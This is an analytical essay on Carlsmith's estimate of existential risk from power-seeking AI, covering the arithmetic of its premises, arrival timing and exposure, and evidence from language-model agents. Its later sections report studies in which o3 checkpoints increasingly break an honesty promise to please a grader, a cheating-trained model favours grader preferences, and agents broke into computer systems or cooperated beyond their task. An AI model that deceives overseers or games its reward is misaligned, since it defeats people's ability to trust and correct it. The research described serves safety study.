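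Wallace's review shows how this can happen. He suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system, and he was sceptical that developers would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, developers who can build APS systems will probably have a good idea of what those systems want. But if APS systems arrive through large-scale training that leaves their goals obscure, both expectations will have been wrong, and his 30% for Alignment Difficulty should probably rise. His new overall risk would then be higher than 17%. Simple multiplication therefore changes Wallace's estimate more than any other reviewer's, but is also less reliable for him than for most of them.

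Rigidity needs to hold only for the product of the later premises' probabilities. New evidence might raise Incentives from 80% to 100%, because companies are already building agents, and lower High-Impact Failures from 65% to 52%, because governments have started to respond. The product of the two would still be 52%, so Carlsmith's conditional risk would still be 7.9%. Evidence that clearly affects one later premise therefore doesn't by itself show that the conditional risk has changed.

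### What the May 2022 revision must have involved

Carlsmith's own estimate rose from about 5% in April 2021 to above 10% by May 2022. A higher first premise can't explain this increase within the six-premise argument. Even at 100%, it gives only 7.9%. To reach 10%, his conditional risk must have risen too:

| First premise in 2022 | Conditional risk needed for 10% overall | Increase over 7.9% |
|---|---|---|
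| 65% | 15.4% | 95% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 58% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% |

This conclusion might not hold if Carlsmith's revised estimate includes routes to catastrophe that his six premises leave out. In 2021 he said he would add a percentage point or two for these routes, and his note on the revision may include them. The version of the note at the start of the report seems to update the 5% estimate for the six-premise argument, but a second version describes the new figure as his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

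The allowance could matter more as the first premise becomes more likely. Some of the omitted routes require an APS system, such as one that somebody builds out of curiosity or releases by accident. The risk from these routes should grow by a factor of up to 1.54, like the main product. Other routes involve systems that don't meet the APS definition, and these could cause a catastrophe even if the first premise were false. The next table shows the total risk with the first premise at 100%.

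| Allowance in 2021 | Total if the allowance stays the same | Total if the whole allowance grows by 1.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| 2 points | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Only one of these combinations exceeds 10%. It requires the largest allowance that Carlsmith mentioned, and that whole allowance must depend on APS systems being possible. It also requires a probability above 91% for the first premise, which would have been a very large increase from 65% in a single year.

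A bigger allowance for the omitted routes would make the explanation easier. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith said that most of these routes involve a failure of Incentives or Alignment Difficulty, and that he didn't see them as more than about half of the risk. If they had been half, the total would already have been above 10% in 2021, and the estimate would not have needed revising. His allowance of one or two percentage points makes them between about a sixth and a little over a quarter of the total.

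Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument leaves out the Incentives premise, so it already covers systems that people build without a strong incentive. Raising its first premise to 100% gives 0.35 × 0.20, or 7%, which is even further from 10% than the six-premise result.

The arithmetic makes it very likely that Carlsmith also raised his probabilities for the later premises, and his own account confirms it. In his Harvard talk of March 2022, two months before the note, he was already above 10% and said he had raised his numbers "especially for premises two through five" (Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment). He hadn't settled on new values for them, but modest increases would have been enough to pass 10%. With the first premise still at 65%, raising these four from 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 95%, 48%, 77% and 48% gives an overall risk of 10.4%,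 whereas raising only the first premise, even to 100%, would leave the risk below 10%.

In the talk he also worried that using so many premises had made his estimate too low, an error called the multiple-stage fallacy. He later explained that 8% reflected less worry than he expected to feel if he were actually facing such systems. Both reasons concern mistakes in the original estimates, so the revision is not an example of AI progress alone doubling the risk.

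### Counting the same news twice

A person who sees AI improve quickly may want to raise both the probability of the first premise and the conditional risk. This is sometimes right, but it is double counting if the only reason for both changes is that AI has arrived.

Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's numbers and becomes certain of the first premise. Their overall risk rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. They then decide that the later premises should also go up because dangerous AI is no longer hypothetical, and they raise the conditional risk by the same factor of 1.54. This brings their answer to 12.2%, but it counts the same fact twice, since that fact was the whole reason for the first increase. The same mistake in the boat example would be finding no sign, raising the risk of death from 8% to 10%, and then raising it again to 12.5% because there really is a waterfall.

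People can also make the same mistake when dividing. Someone might raise their overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.9% because APS systems now seem certain to be possible. If they later calculate their conditional risk by dividing 7.9% by their old 65%, they will get 12.2% and think they have become more pessimistic about alignment or disempowerment. Dividing by their new 100% gives 7.9%, the same conditional risk as before.

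One way to avoid double counting is to imagine that, in 2021, a perfectly reliable source had told Carlsmith that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and nothing more. His estimate would have gone to 7.9%. Later news should change it further only if it adds to what the source told him. A better score on a mathematics benchmark might make a sceptic more confident that APS systems are coming, but Carlsmith would already have known that. News that a new training method reliably prevents models from deceiving their developers would be new to him, and would lower his conditional risk. The source also gave no arrival date, so learning that the systems would come in 2028 rather than 2065 could change his estimate too.

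A single event can pass this test and still count towards the first premise. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's exercise published its own login details for other agents to use. This was some evidence of strategic awareness, which is part of the first premise. The agent also cooperated with others in a way its task did not call for, which bears on how hard it is to prevent unintended behaviour. The event can count in both places because each use relies on a different fact about what the agent did.

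## How an earlier arrival date changes preparation and exposure

"By 2070" covers APS systems that arrive in 2030 as well as those that arrive in 2069. Carlsmith's conditional risk of 7.9% is therefore an average over arrival dates. New evidence about the arrival date can change that average even if the estimated risk for each date stays the same.

### The average over arrival dates

Divide the years up to 2070 into n periods. Let w₁ be the probability that APS systems arrive in the first period, given that they arrive by 2070, and let r₁ be the risk of catastrophe by 2070 if they do. Then

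conditional risk = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ

Because the weights w add up to 100%, moving weight between periods changes the average risk only if the risk differs between them. When it does, the average moves towards the risk in the periods that gain weight, and rigidity fails.

Carlsmith did not estimate the risk separately for different arrival dates, but Lifland (2022) did so for AGI in *Forecasting thread* and invited others to add their own estimates. The last column of the table replaces Lifland's probabilities for the arrival date with invented ones that reflect shorter timelines. It omits the years before 2025 because they have passed.

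| AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe (Lifland) | Probability in 2022 (Lifland) | Illustrative probability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | none |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 45% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 35% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 8% |
| Average risk | | 50.45% | about 56% |

The new average is 0.45 × 60% + 0.35 × 55% + 0.12 × 50% + 0.08 × 45%, or 55.9%. For someone with Lifland's views, a very large change in timelines raises the risk by less than six percentage points. Even certainty that AGI will arrive before 2030 would raise the risk only to 60%.

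These forecasts are about AGI, which Lifland did not define, rather than APS systems, and they have no deadline for the catastrophe. They can show how sensitive a risk estimate is to the arrival date, but they can't be used as the values of r in Carlsmith's argument.

Others thought the date mattered much more. Lifland's thread led to a Metaculus forecasting question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), where the risk falls from 50% for arrival in 2025–2029 to 28% for the 2030s and 15% for 2060 or later. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligent AI arriving in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. The next table applies McAleese's rule to arrival in 2027, 2035,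 2050 and 2065.

| Arrival | Lifland | Metaculus | McAleese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| 2030s | 55% | 28% | 37% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 16% | 22% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 15% | 7% |
| Average with Lifland's 2022 dates | 50% | 22% | 22% |
| Average with the illustrative dates | 56% | 35% | 36% |

The same change in dates multiplies the risk by 1.1 on Lifland's figures and by about 1.6 on the other two. The larger factor slightly exceeds the 1.54 by which Carlsmith's estimate would grow if he became certain of the first premise. All three sets of figures are guesses, and they differ far too much on how fast risk falls with time for averaging to settle the disagreement.

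Carlsmith's average risk of 7.9% already gave considerable weight to early dates. He estimated a chance of about 20% that APS systems would arrive by 2030 and 65% that they would arrive by 2070, which implies a 31% chance (20/65) of arrival by 2030 if they arrive by 2070. If arrival by 2030 is twice as dangerous as later arrival, the risk must be 12.1% for early arrival and 6.0% for late arrival to average 7.9%. Raising the weight on early arrival from 31% to 45% then increases the average to only 8.8%. Raising the weight to 76%, which corresponds to a median arrival date of 2028 in the earlier calculation, increases the average to 10.6%.

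### The case that early arrival is more dangerous

Several of Carlsmith's conditional estimates assume that people will have time to prepare. In explaining his 40% for Alignment Difficulty, he remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. If APS systems arrive in 2028, researchers will have had seven of those years. He doubted High-Impact Failures partly because he expected the world to have seen many warning shots beforehand. He also thought a trillion-dollar failure was less likely to grow into disempowerment if AI capabilities increased slowly.

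In 2022, Kokotajlo put a similar argument to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano then gave about a 15% chance of a "singularity", roughly a point at which AI transforms the world very quickly, by 2030 and about 40% by 2040. Christiano asked whether shorter timelines should change his other views about AI risk. Kokotajlo thought most of them could stay the same. But if Christiano raised his 2030 estimate to 50%, Kokotajlo expected him to become more pessimistic about governments, international coordination, alignment research and the chance of useful warning shots, and to give a significantly higher probability of catastrophe.

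Kokotajlo described what he took to be Christiano's median future. In this scenario, humans in 2035 still control large organisations of cheap and very capable AI systems that lack a few crucial skills. Minor AI disasters have served as warnings, policymakers understand the risks, and countries have probably signed treaties. Alignment research has had 13 more years, and ten times as many outstanding researchers have at least five years' experience. The singularity is more than five years away. Kokotajlo thought humanity had a better than even chance in that world, but he expected AI to arrive before most of this preparation could happen.

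A growing field loses more than a proportional share of its work when the deadline moves forward, because it would have done most of the work in the final years. If work grows at a rate g each year, bringing arrival forward by seven years removes a share of about

1 − (1 + g)^(−7)

of the total. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, a movement closely involved in AI safety, at 10% to 25% a year. If alignment research grew at those rates, moving arrival from 2035 to 2028 would remove between 49% and 79% of all the work that researchers would otherwise have done.

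Halving the work done before advanced AI arrives may reduce protection by less than half, because researchers may solve the easiest problems first. If each doubling of the total work lowers the risk by the same amount, and the total grows exponentially at a steady rate, the risk falls by the same amount each year. This would produce the straight-line decline that McAleese guessed after considering both diminishing returns and a growing number of researchers.

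An earlier arrival also gives institutions less time to prepare. Forethought, a research organisation, compared futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, few industries other than software have adopted much AI, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research, and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. By 2035, governments and companies would have had years to get used to AI at roughly its present level and might be better at using it to protect themselves.

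Some of this preparation has begun since Forethought published the note in January 2026. In September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. A forecaster who assumed in 2022 that governments and companies would be wholly unprepared for an early arrival should therefore expect slightly more preparation, but the accord is weak evidence that they are ready.

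Forethought concluded that the risk of an AI takeover is quite likely lower if AI arrives later, but it did not give a probability of takeover for each date. In an appendix, it estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. The estimate is higher for arrival in 2035 than for either of the other two dates, partly because extreme concentrations of human power seem more likely if AI arrives very early, and authoritarian countries may have more influence after a long delay. Carlsmith's conditional risk covers only disempowerment by AI, so it excludes both effects.

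### The case that waiting helps less, or makes things worse

Extra years help only if people use them to prepare. Carlsmith compares AI risk with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse more than 30 years later. Warnings can also lead to superficial fixes. For example, developers who penalise an AI system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect.

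Lifland's explanation of the forecasts shows why timelines might matter only moderately. Of the roughly 50% chance of success, Lifland gave 10 percentage points to worlds where alignment turns out to be fairly easy, so extra time would matter little. Another 20 points went to worlds where hard technical work succeeds, probably with much help from weaker AI systems, and Lifland thought extra time would matter most there. The last 20 points went to worlds where governments or companies also slow development. A delay in those worlds might produce more warning shots, but it might also put less cautious developers in the lead.

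Later alignment research can also be worth more than earlier research. In 2022 nobody could be sure what kind of AI would become dangerous, and a researcher who studied the wrong kind might learn little of use. McAleese expected research to become more relevant as the arrival of superintelligence approached. If timelines are short, the systems available for study now are probably similar to the ones that will become dangerous. Because of this possibility, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) focuses on safety measures that developers can add to current systems and leaves more foundational research out of scope. But that approach would help little if safe APS systems turned out to require the foundational research.

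Early arrival could also leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump in capability. If researchers discover how to build APS systems only after chips have become extremely cheap, developers could immediately run huge numbers of copies or scale up their systems, and many more organisations could afford to build them. McAleese thought that this surplus, called a hardware overhang, would worsen competition and leave developers with smaller safety teams. If the discovery came earlier, only a few large companies could use it, and governments could watch them more easily.

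A delay in AI development can allow more safety work or lead to a faster race. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models computing power that doubles every six months. After a year's pause, a company has four times as much and can repeat its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Gan's cautious company uses much of the surplus for safety research. A reckless company could keep using half for capability research and, under the model's assumptions, progress twice as fast as it would have a year earlier from the same starting point.

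Gan's other paper supports the worry about more competitors. Each company gains the full commercial advantage of arriving first but bears only part of the added danger. In the calibrated cases of the paper's model, adding companies raises total risk even when each one devotes less of its computing power to capability research. This doesn't show that later arrival would bring more competitors, since rising costs or mergers could reduce their number.

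Some arguments for early arrival concern dangers outside Carlsmith's argument. Aligned superintelligence might help prevent engineered pandemics and other disasters. McAleese, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, put the combined risk this century from new technologies other than AI at about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. These risks matter to whether a delay would be good overall, but they affect Carlsmith's conditional risk only indirectly, for example if a war makes it harder for countries to cooperate on AI.

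### The reason for the date matters

Two worlds where AI arrives in 2042 could have very different levels of risk. In one, AI research is difficult and progress is slow. In the other, which Kokotajlo described in a reply to Lifland's thread, a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a 15-year ban, and then North Korea builds AGI using much cheaper and more powerful chips. Because Kokotajlo expected AI to arrive early, he thought a late date would often mean that something strange had happened, so his risk estimates for late dates were higher than he had expected. They were also much less certain than those for early dates.

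The same reasoning applies to early dates. In 2022 Lifland gave AGI only a 9% chance of arriving before 2030, so its arrival by then would have been a surprise, perhaps the result of a sudden breakthrough. AGI in 2029 now looks much more like the continuation of a trend that researchers and governments have had several years to notice. The two situations may not be equally dangerous, so Lifland's 60% could be too high or too low for the second.

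Forethought's strongest argument is that if AI arrives earlier, it will tend to improve faster afterwards. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to manufacture more chips. The fastest of these processes are likely to be automated first, so early arrival may mean that rapid software improvements drive the next stage. If each improvement is difficult and slow, AI will tend to arrive later and improve more gradually. This link does not hold if a ban causes the delay, because computing power keeps growing while research is paused.

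The speed of AI progress after arrival matters because many safety plans rely on trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones. If capabilities jump before anyone can use the weaker systems, these plans may fail. An earlier arrival caused by faster AI research is therefore worse than the same arrival date with a slow transition. A forecaster who brings the date forward because AI is accelerating its own development also has a reason to raise the probability of Disempowerment.

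Months during the transition may be worth more than years before it. Gan models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At each moment, the rate of catastrophe in the model is

(danger of the current systems + danger of advancing × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S measures safety knowledge. At full speed the transition lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A year of safety research at its normal level multiplies the later danger by about 0.36, and adding a year-long pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 40%.

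This fall of 35 percentage points is much larger than the one point McAleese expected from an additional year before arrival. But Gan did not measure how much a year of safety research would help. He took both the 75% and the 40% from an example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research to fit them. In his model, a pause would increase the risk if safety research achieved nothing, because the current systems would remain dangerous for longer. The comparison shows how much may depend on the last few months, but it can't be used to estimate how much risk an extra year would remove.

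Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also distinguishes time before the first powerful systems from time after them. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before using it fully. However, the analysis gives great weight to people alive now, who might die before AI could cure them. Bostrom says in a note on the online version that he does not address which timing would minimise existential risk, so the paper can't show that early arrival would lower Carlsmith's estimate.

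Preparing for early arrival can make sense even when the level of risk is unknown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an argument that compares the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 after preparation in the 2020s, the apparent downside is that investment in testing, expertise and monitoring came early, and that investment would be useful anyway. This is a reason to act sooner, but it is not evidence about the arrival date or the conditional risk.

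### More years in which something can go wrong

Earlier arrival also lengthens the exposure period, the years between the arrival date and 2070. Suppose that once APS systems are possible, they have a constant 1% annual rate of causing a catastrophe. Let H be this rate multiplied by the number of years of exposure. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the systems arrive at the end of 2030, H is 0.01 × 40, or 0.4, and the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2070 is 33%. If they arrive at the end of 2060, H is 0.1 and the probability is 9.5%. The systems are equally dangerous in both cases, but the earlier arrival leaves four times as many years in which they could cause a catastrophe.

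The rate might be constant, or most of the danger might come in the first few years, before people learn to control the systems or while companies are racing to improve them. The danger might also fade gradually as defences improve. The table compares three invented patterns.

| Arrival at end of | 1% a year | 8% a year for five years, then none | 1% a year at first, halving every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
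| 2030 | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| 2040 | 26% | 33% | 12% |
| 2050 | 18% | 33% | 10% |
| 2060 | 9.5% | 33% | 7% |
| 2068 | 2% | 15% | 2% |

If all the danger comes in the first five years after arrival, moving arrival from 2050 to 2030 adds 20 years of exposure but no risk. Under this assumption, the arrival date affects the risk only if it falls less than five years before the 2070 deadline.

In Gan's model, about three-quarters of the danger in a full-speed transition is concentrated in the last three months, when AI moves through the second half of the capability scale. Gan assumes that the danger ends when the transition does, for example because AI still under human control can help align its successors. McAleese also treats the creation of superintelligence as a single risky step, because an aligned superintelligence could prevent later disasters.

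Carlsmith describes ways the danger could last much longer. Many companies and countries could use APS systems, and some of these systems might behave well for years before they had a good opportunity to seek power. Capabilities might rise gradually while serious failures continued. Early arrival would then matter more, because each additional year would bring more chances of failure. Each year would also bring more chances to solve the underlying problem, so assuming a constant annual risk over 40 years is probably too simple.

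Carlsmith's bar for APS systems is also low enough that the first systems to meet it might be unable to take over the world, so exposure to them is a poor measure of exposure to systems that could. Suppose the dangerous years start 15 years after the first APS systems and last for five. If APS systems arrive at the end of 2030, all five dangerous years come before 2070. If they arrive at the end of 2060, the danger starts in 2075 and adds nothing to the risk by 2070.

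### Separating "more dangerous" from "sooner"

Preparation and exposure affect different premises. The table gives the most likely direct effects of earlier arrival, assuming that less time to prepare makes AI more dangerous.

| Later premise | Less preparation | More exposure before 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Little effect | Little effect |
| Alignment Difficulty | Higher, because researchers have had less time | Unclear, because research continues after arrival |
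| High-Impact Failures | Higher, with fewer warnings and weaker rules | Higher, with more years for costly failures |
| Disempowerment | Higher, with weaker defences | Higher if failures take years to grow |
| Catastrophe | Little effect | Little effect |

Small changes to several premises can compound. If less preparation raised the probabilities of Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment by a tenth each, the conditional risk would rise by a third, from 7.9% to 10.5%. A forecaster who raised all three again to account for greater exposure would need to check whether the danger lasts long enough to justify the second increase.

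When risk is measured up to a fixed date, it is hard to tell whether an earlier arrival raises it through less preparation or longer exposure. Suppose the systems and the level of preparation stay the same, and the danger after arrival is a constant 1% a year. Moving arrival from 2060 to 2030 then makes the total risk up to 2070 about 3.5 times as high. If the risk is measured up to 2100 instead, the same change raises it from 33% to 50%, a factor of 1.5.

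The additional risk by 2070 matters to people who expect to be alive then, but some of it may be a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened in 2080 or 2090. That part of the increase is little evidence about whether humanity will eventually survive the development of AI.

In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Lifland estimated a 35% to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2070, compared with 30% through Carlsmith's six premises. Lifland's forecasts by arrival date have no deadline and average about 50%. Some of the difference probably comes from catastrophes after 2070, though Lifland may also have changed other views between the two sets of forecasts.

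Forecasters could separate the effect of preparation from that of exposure by estimating the risk within 20 years of arrival, whatever the arrival date. At a constant 1% a year, that risk is 18% for arrival in either 2030 or 2060. If forecasters expect poor preparation to raise the annual risk to 1.5% for arrival in 2030, the 20-year risk is 26%, and the extra eight percentage points come entirely from preparation. Under the same assumptions, the risk by 2070 is 45% for arrival in 2030 and about 10% for arrival in 2060. Longer exposure alone accounts for about 23 points of that gap, and the higher annual risk accounts for the other 12.

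## What language-model agents reveal about the later premises

In 2021, a forecaster who imagined APS systems arriving by 2070 had to allow for many kinds of AI, such as larger versions of AlphaGo, collections of narrow tools, or something nobody had invented yet. The progress that shortened timelines has also made it much more likely that APS systems will be language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to complete tasks and then connect to tools. Carlsmith's later premises cover every kind of APS system, so their probabilities should now move towards the probabilities for language-model agents. They could move up or down, depending on whether these agents are more or less dangerous than the alternatives. The agents' capabilities have already raised the probability of the first premise, so only other evidence about the agents should change the probabilities of the later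 ones.

### Wallace's linked doubts

David Wallace suspected that building an APS system requires understanding its goals and that training data is too crude a way to teach those goals. These suspicions help explain both his 10% for the first premise and his 30% for Alignment Difficulty, so one discovery can change both estimates.

The following numbers are invented to match Wallace's answers and illustrate how the two premises are connected. Suppose Wallace was 80% confident that building APS systems requires understanding their goals, and gave a 5% chance that they become possible by 2070 if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The probability of the first premise is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. Suppose he also thought Alignment Difficulty was 7.5% likely if developers need that understanding and 45% likely if they don't.

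If APS systems become possible, the chance that developers needed the understanding falls from 80% to 40% (4% divided by 10%), because the systems are more likely to arrive if they are easy to build. The probability of Alignment Difficulty, given the first premise, is therefore 0.4 × 7.5% + 0.6 × 45%, or 30%.

If Wallace learned only that APS systems were possible, he should keep his 30% for Alignment Difficulty, and the product of his premises would rise from 1.7% to 17%. If he also learned that developers had built them through training, without understanding their goals, Alignment Difficulty would rise to 45% and the product to about 26%. He had already allowed for some of this in his 30%, so it rises by half rather than sixfold.

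Developers have made a lot of progress without that understanding. They choose what training rewards, then have to investigate what the model has learned to pursue. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) retrained copies of an OpenAI model on thousands of invented documents to find out whose preferences it followed. This indirect method would have been unnecessary if the model's developers had already known.

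Wallace could reply that no existing agent can run a research programme or a political campaign, and that the remaining progress may require the understanding he had in mind. The anonymous software engineer who reviewed Carlsmith's draft similarly suggested that developers may need better control over AI decisions to make AI more capable. A business has little use for an agent that misreads its instructions. But every advance that comes from more training weakens this reply. Carlsmith never relied on Wallace's link between building and understanding, so the same evidence should change his 40% for Alignment Difficulty much less.

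### Incentives: companies want agents that plan

Carlsmith gave several reasons for doubting that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems. Many tasks, such as translation and classifying proteins, did not seem to need planning. Specialised systems might be more efficient, as specialised workers are in a factory. The AI systems of 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which might have indicated what would be valuable later. Companies might also avoid systems that plan because such systems are dangerous or might deserve moral concern.

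Existing systems now suggest the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic already earn revenue from coding agents, which have to plan, test their work and change course. AI companies also have a strong reason to use agents themselves, since METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic relies on agents internally even though its *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm as less likely from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company.

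Hardly anybody buys strategic awareness as a separate feature. Carlsmith expected that it might emerge anyway, either because the most efficient way to build a useful system also produces it, or because it is a by-product of sophistication. Language models fit this expectation well, because removing their knowledge of the world would probably make them worse products.

Danger has not deterred AI companies much so far. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems in 2026, and both companies have continued to release new models. A much worse accident or a strict law could still change the incentives, so it is not certain that companies will keep deploying dangerous systems.

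Raising Incentives from 80% to 95% would increase Carlsmith's conditional risk from 7.9% to 9.4%, and raising it to 100% would increase the risk only to 9.9%. The effect is larger for reviewers who doubted this premise more. Neel Nanda gave it 50%, and raising that to 95% would increase Nanda's conditional risk from 14% to about 26%. The software engineer also gave 50%, partly because demand for machine learning might slow down, but it has not slowed.

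### Why language agents looked easier to align

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) uses Carlsmith's probabilities to make the most detailed argument that language-model agents should lower the probabilities of the later premises. It defines a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment it describes, such agents lived in a simulated town. One agent started the day with the goal of running in a local election and went around asking for votes, and by evening the whole town was discussing its campaign.

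Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this design helps with three problems. The first is that a mathematical reward may not match what the designer wants. Researchers once tried to teach an AI system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. A designer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and a good language model won't interpret that as an instruction to turn the brick over.

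A system may also learn to pursue a means to its goal instead of the goal itself. An agent trained to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use. A language agent can work out that spare keys are useless. Finally, people struggle to interpret the numbers inside a neural network, but they can read a language agent's goals and plans. They could have a weaker AI system read the plans and stop any agent whose plans include seizing power.

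On this basis, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reduced Carlsmith's probabilities for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment by a factor of ten and halved High-Impact Failures. They left Catastrophe unchanged and omitted Incentives. The product of the four premises fell from about 10% to 0.05%. With milder reductions, halving Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment and cutting High-Impact Failures by a quarter, it fell to 1.9%. Including Carlsmith's 80% for Incentives would make these figures 0.04% and 1.5%, compared with his 7.9%. Like Carlsmith's premises, the argument covers only humans losing control of AI, and Kirk-Giannini later repeated that it does not cover deliberate misuse.

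Part of the argument has held up well. People give agents tasks in plain English, and the agents usually understand them. Misunderstandings like the one over the Lego brick are not typical of today's models.

But the argument assumed that the agent's language model would not have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pointed out that nobody would tell the model that its answers controlled an agent, and that running the agent would not change the model's parameters. They suggested that the safest path might be to keep a model like GPT-4 and give it better memory and tools. They also warned that if language agents performed worse than systems trained by reinforcement learning, developers would invest more in those systems.

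Developers trained the language model by reinforcement learning on the kinds of tasks agents perform, which brought the problem of imperfect rewards back into the part of the agent that was supposed to be safe. The file that stores an agent's goals might contain an instruction to be honest, while training has reinforced finishing the task over being honest.

A related weakness is that the underlying model could be attacked. One reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's online version pointed out that Paul Christiano had worried about such attacks in a similar design, and that his proposed solutions were expensive. A company racing its competitors might not pay for them.

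### Measuring whether a model wants to please its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries only to score well will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. To detect it, they changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

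The researchers wrote descriptions of imaginary worlds in which the grader prefers one thing and the model's users or developers prefer the opposite. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on documents in which, for example, the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code and users like single ones, and another copy on documents with those preferences swapped. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AI systems behaved, so the model could not imitate an AI in the text.

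If f is a feature such as double quotation marks, the measure is

rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably guess that users shared it. The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

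Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more. Results changed little in comparisons that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to everything they read.

A test of honesty had a more worrying result. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who value honesty, or the reverse.

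| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader wanted roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 late in training. The late version could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on that belief.

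Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, that had been rewarded in training for cheating on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Learning to cheat in one setting seems to make a model more responsive to graders' preferences in others.

These numbers may not apply directly to the AI that people use. The versions of o3 had no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its original level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The effect may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning,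 and did not find the effect. Differences between Olmo's and o3's training, in scale or content, might explain this, but a single failed replication can't show which difference mattered.

Theory gives some reason to expect reward-seeking to become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy. Developers need varied training to build generally capable agents, so the training that helps make the first premise true could also encourage reward-seeking.

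Reward-seeking matters for Alignment Difficulty because a reward-seeker can look very attractive to deploy. It scores well on safety tests because it tries to score well on everything. If an aligned model and a reward-seeker would each pass a test 99% of the time, passing it provides no evidence about which one the developer has built.

Wanting a high score is still different from wanting power. Højmark and colleagues suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize control of the process that assigns its reward, but their experiments did not show this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that arguments like Carlsmith's need a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals will seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes that strong version. Someone who agrees with Thorstad could accept every result about o3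 and still give Alignment Difficulty a low probability.

### Readable reasoning can stop being informative

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope that people could read an agent's plans became more realistic when reasoning models appeared, because researchers can search the models' written reasoning for signs of deception. Some of the evidence for reward-seeking comes from this written reasoning. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 openly discussed their graders in about 30% of attempts.

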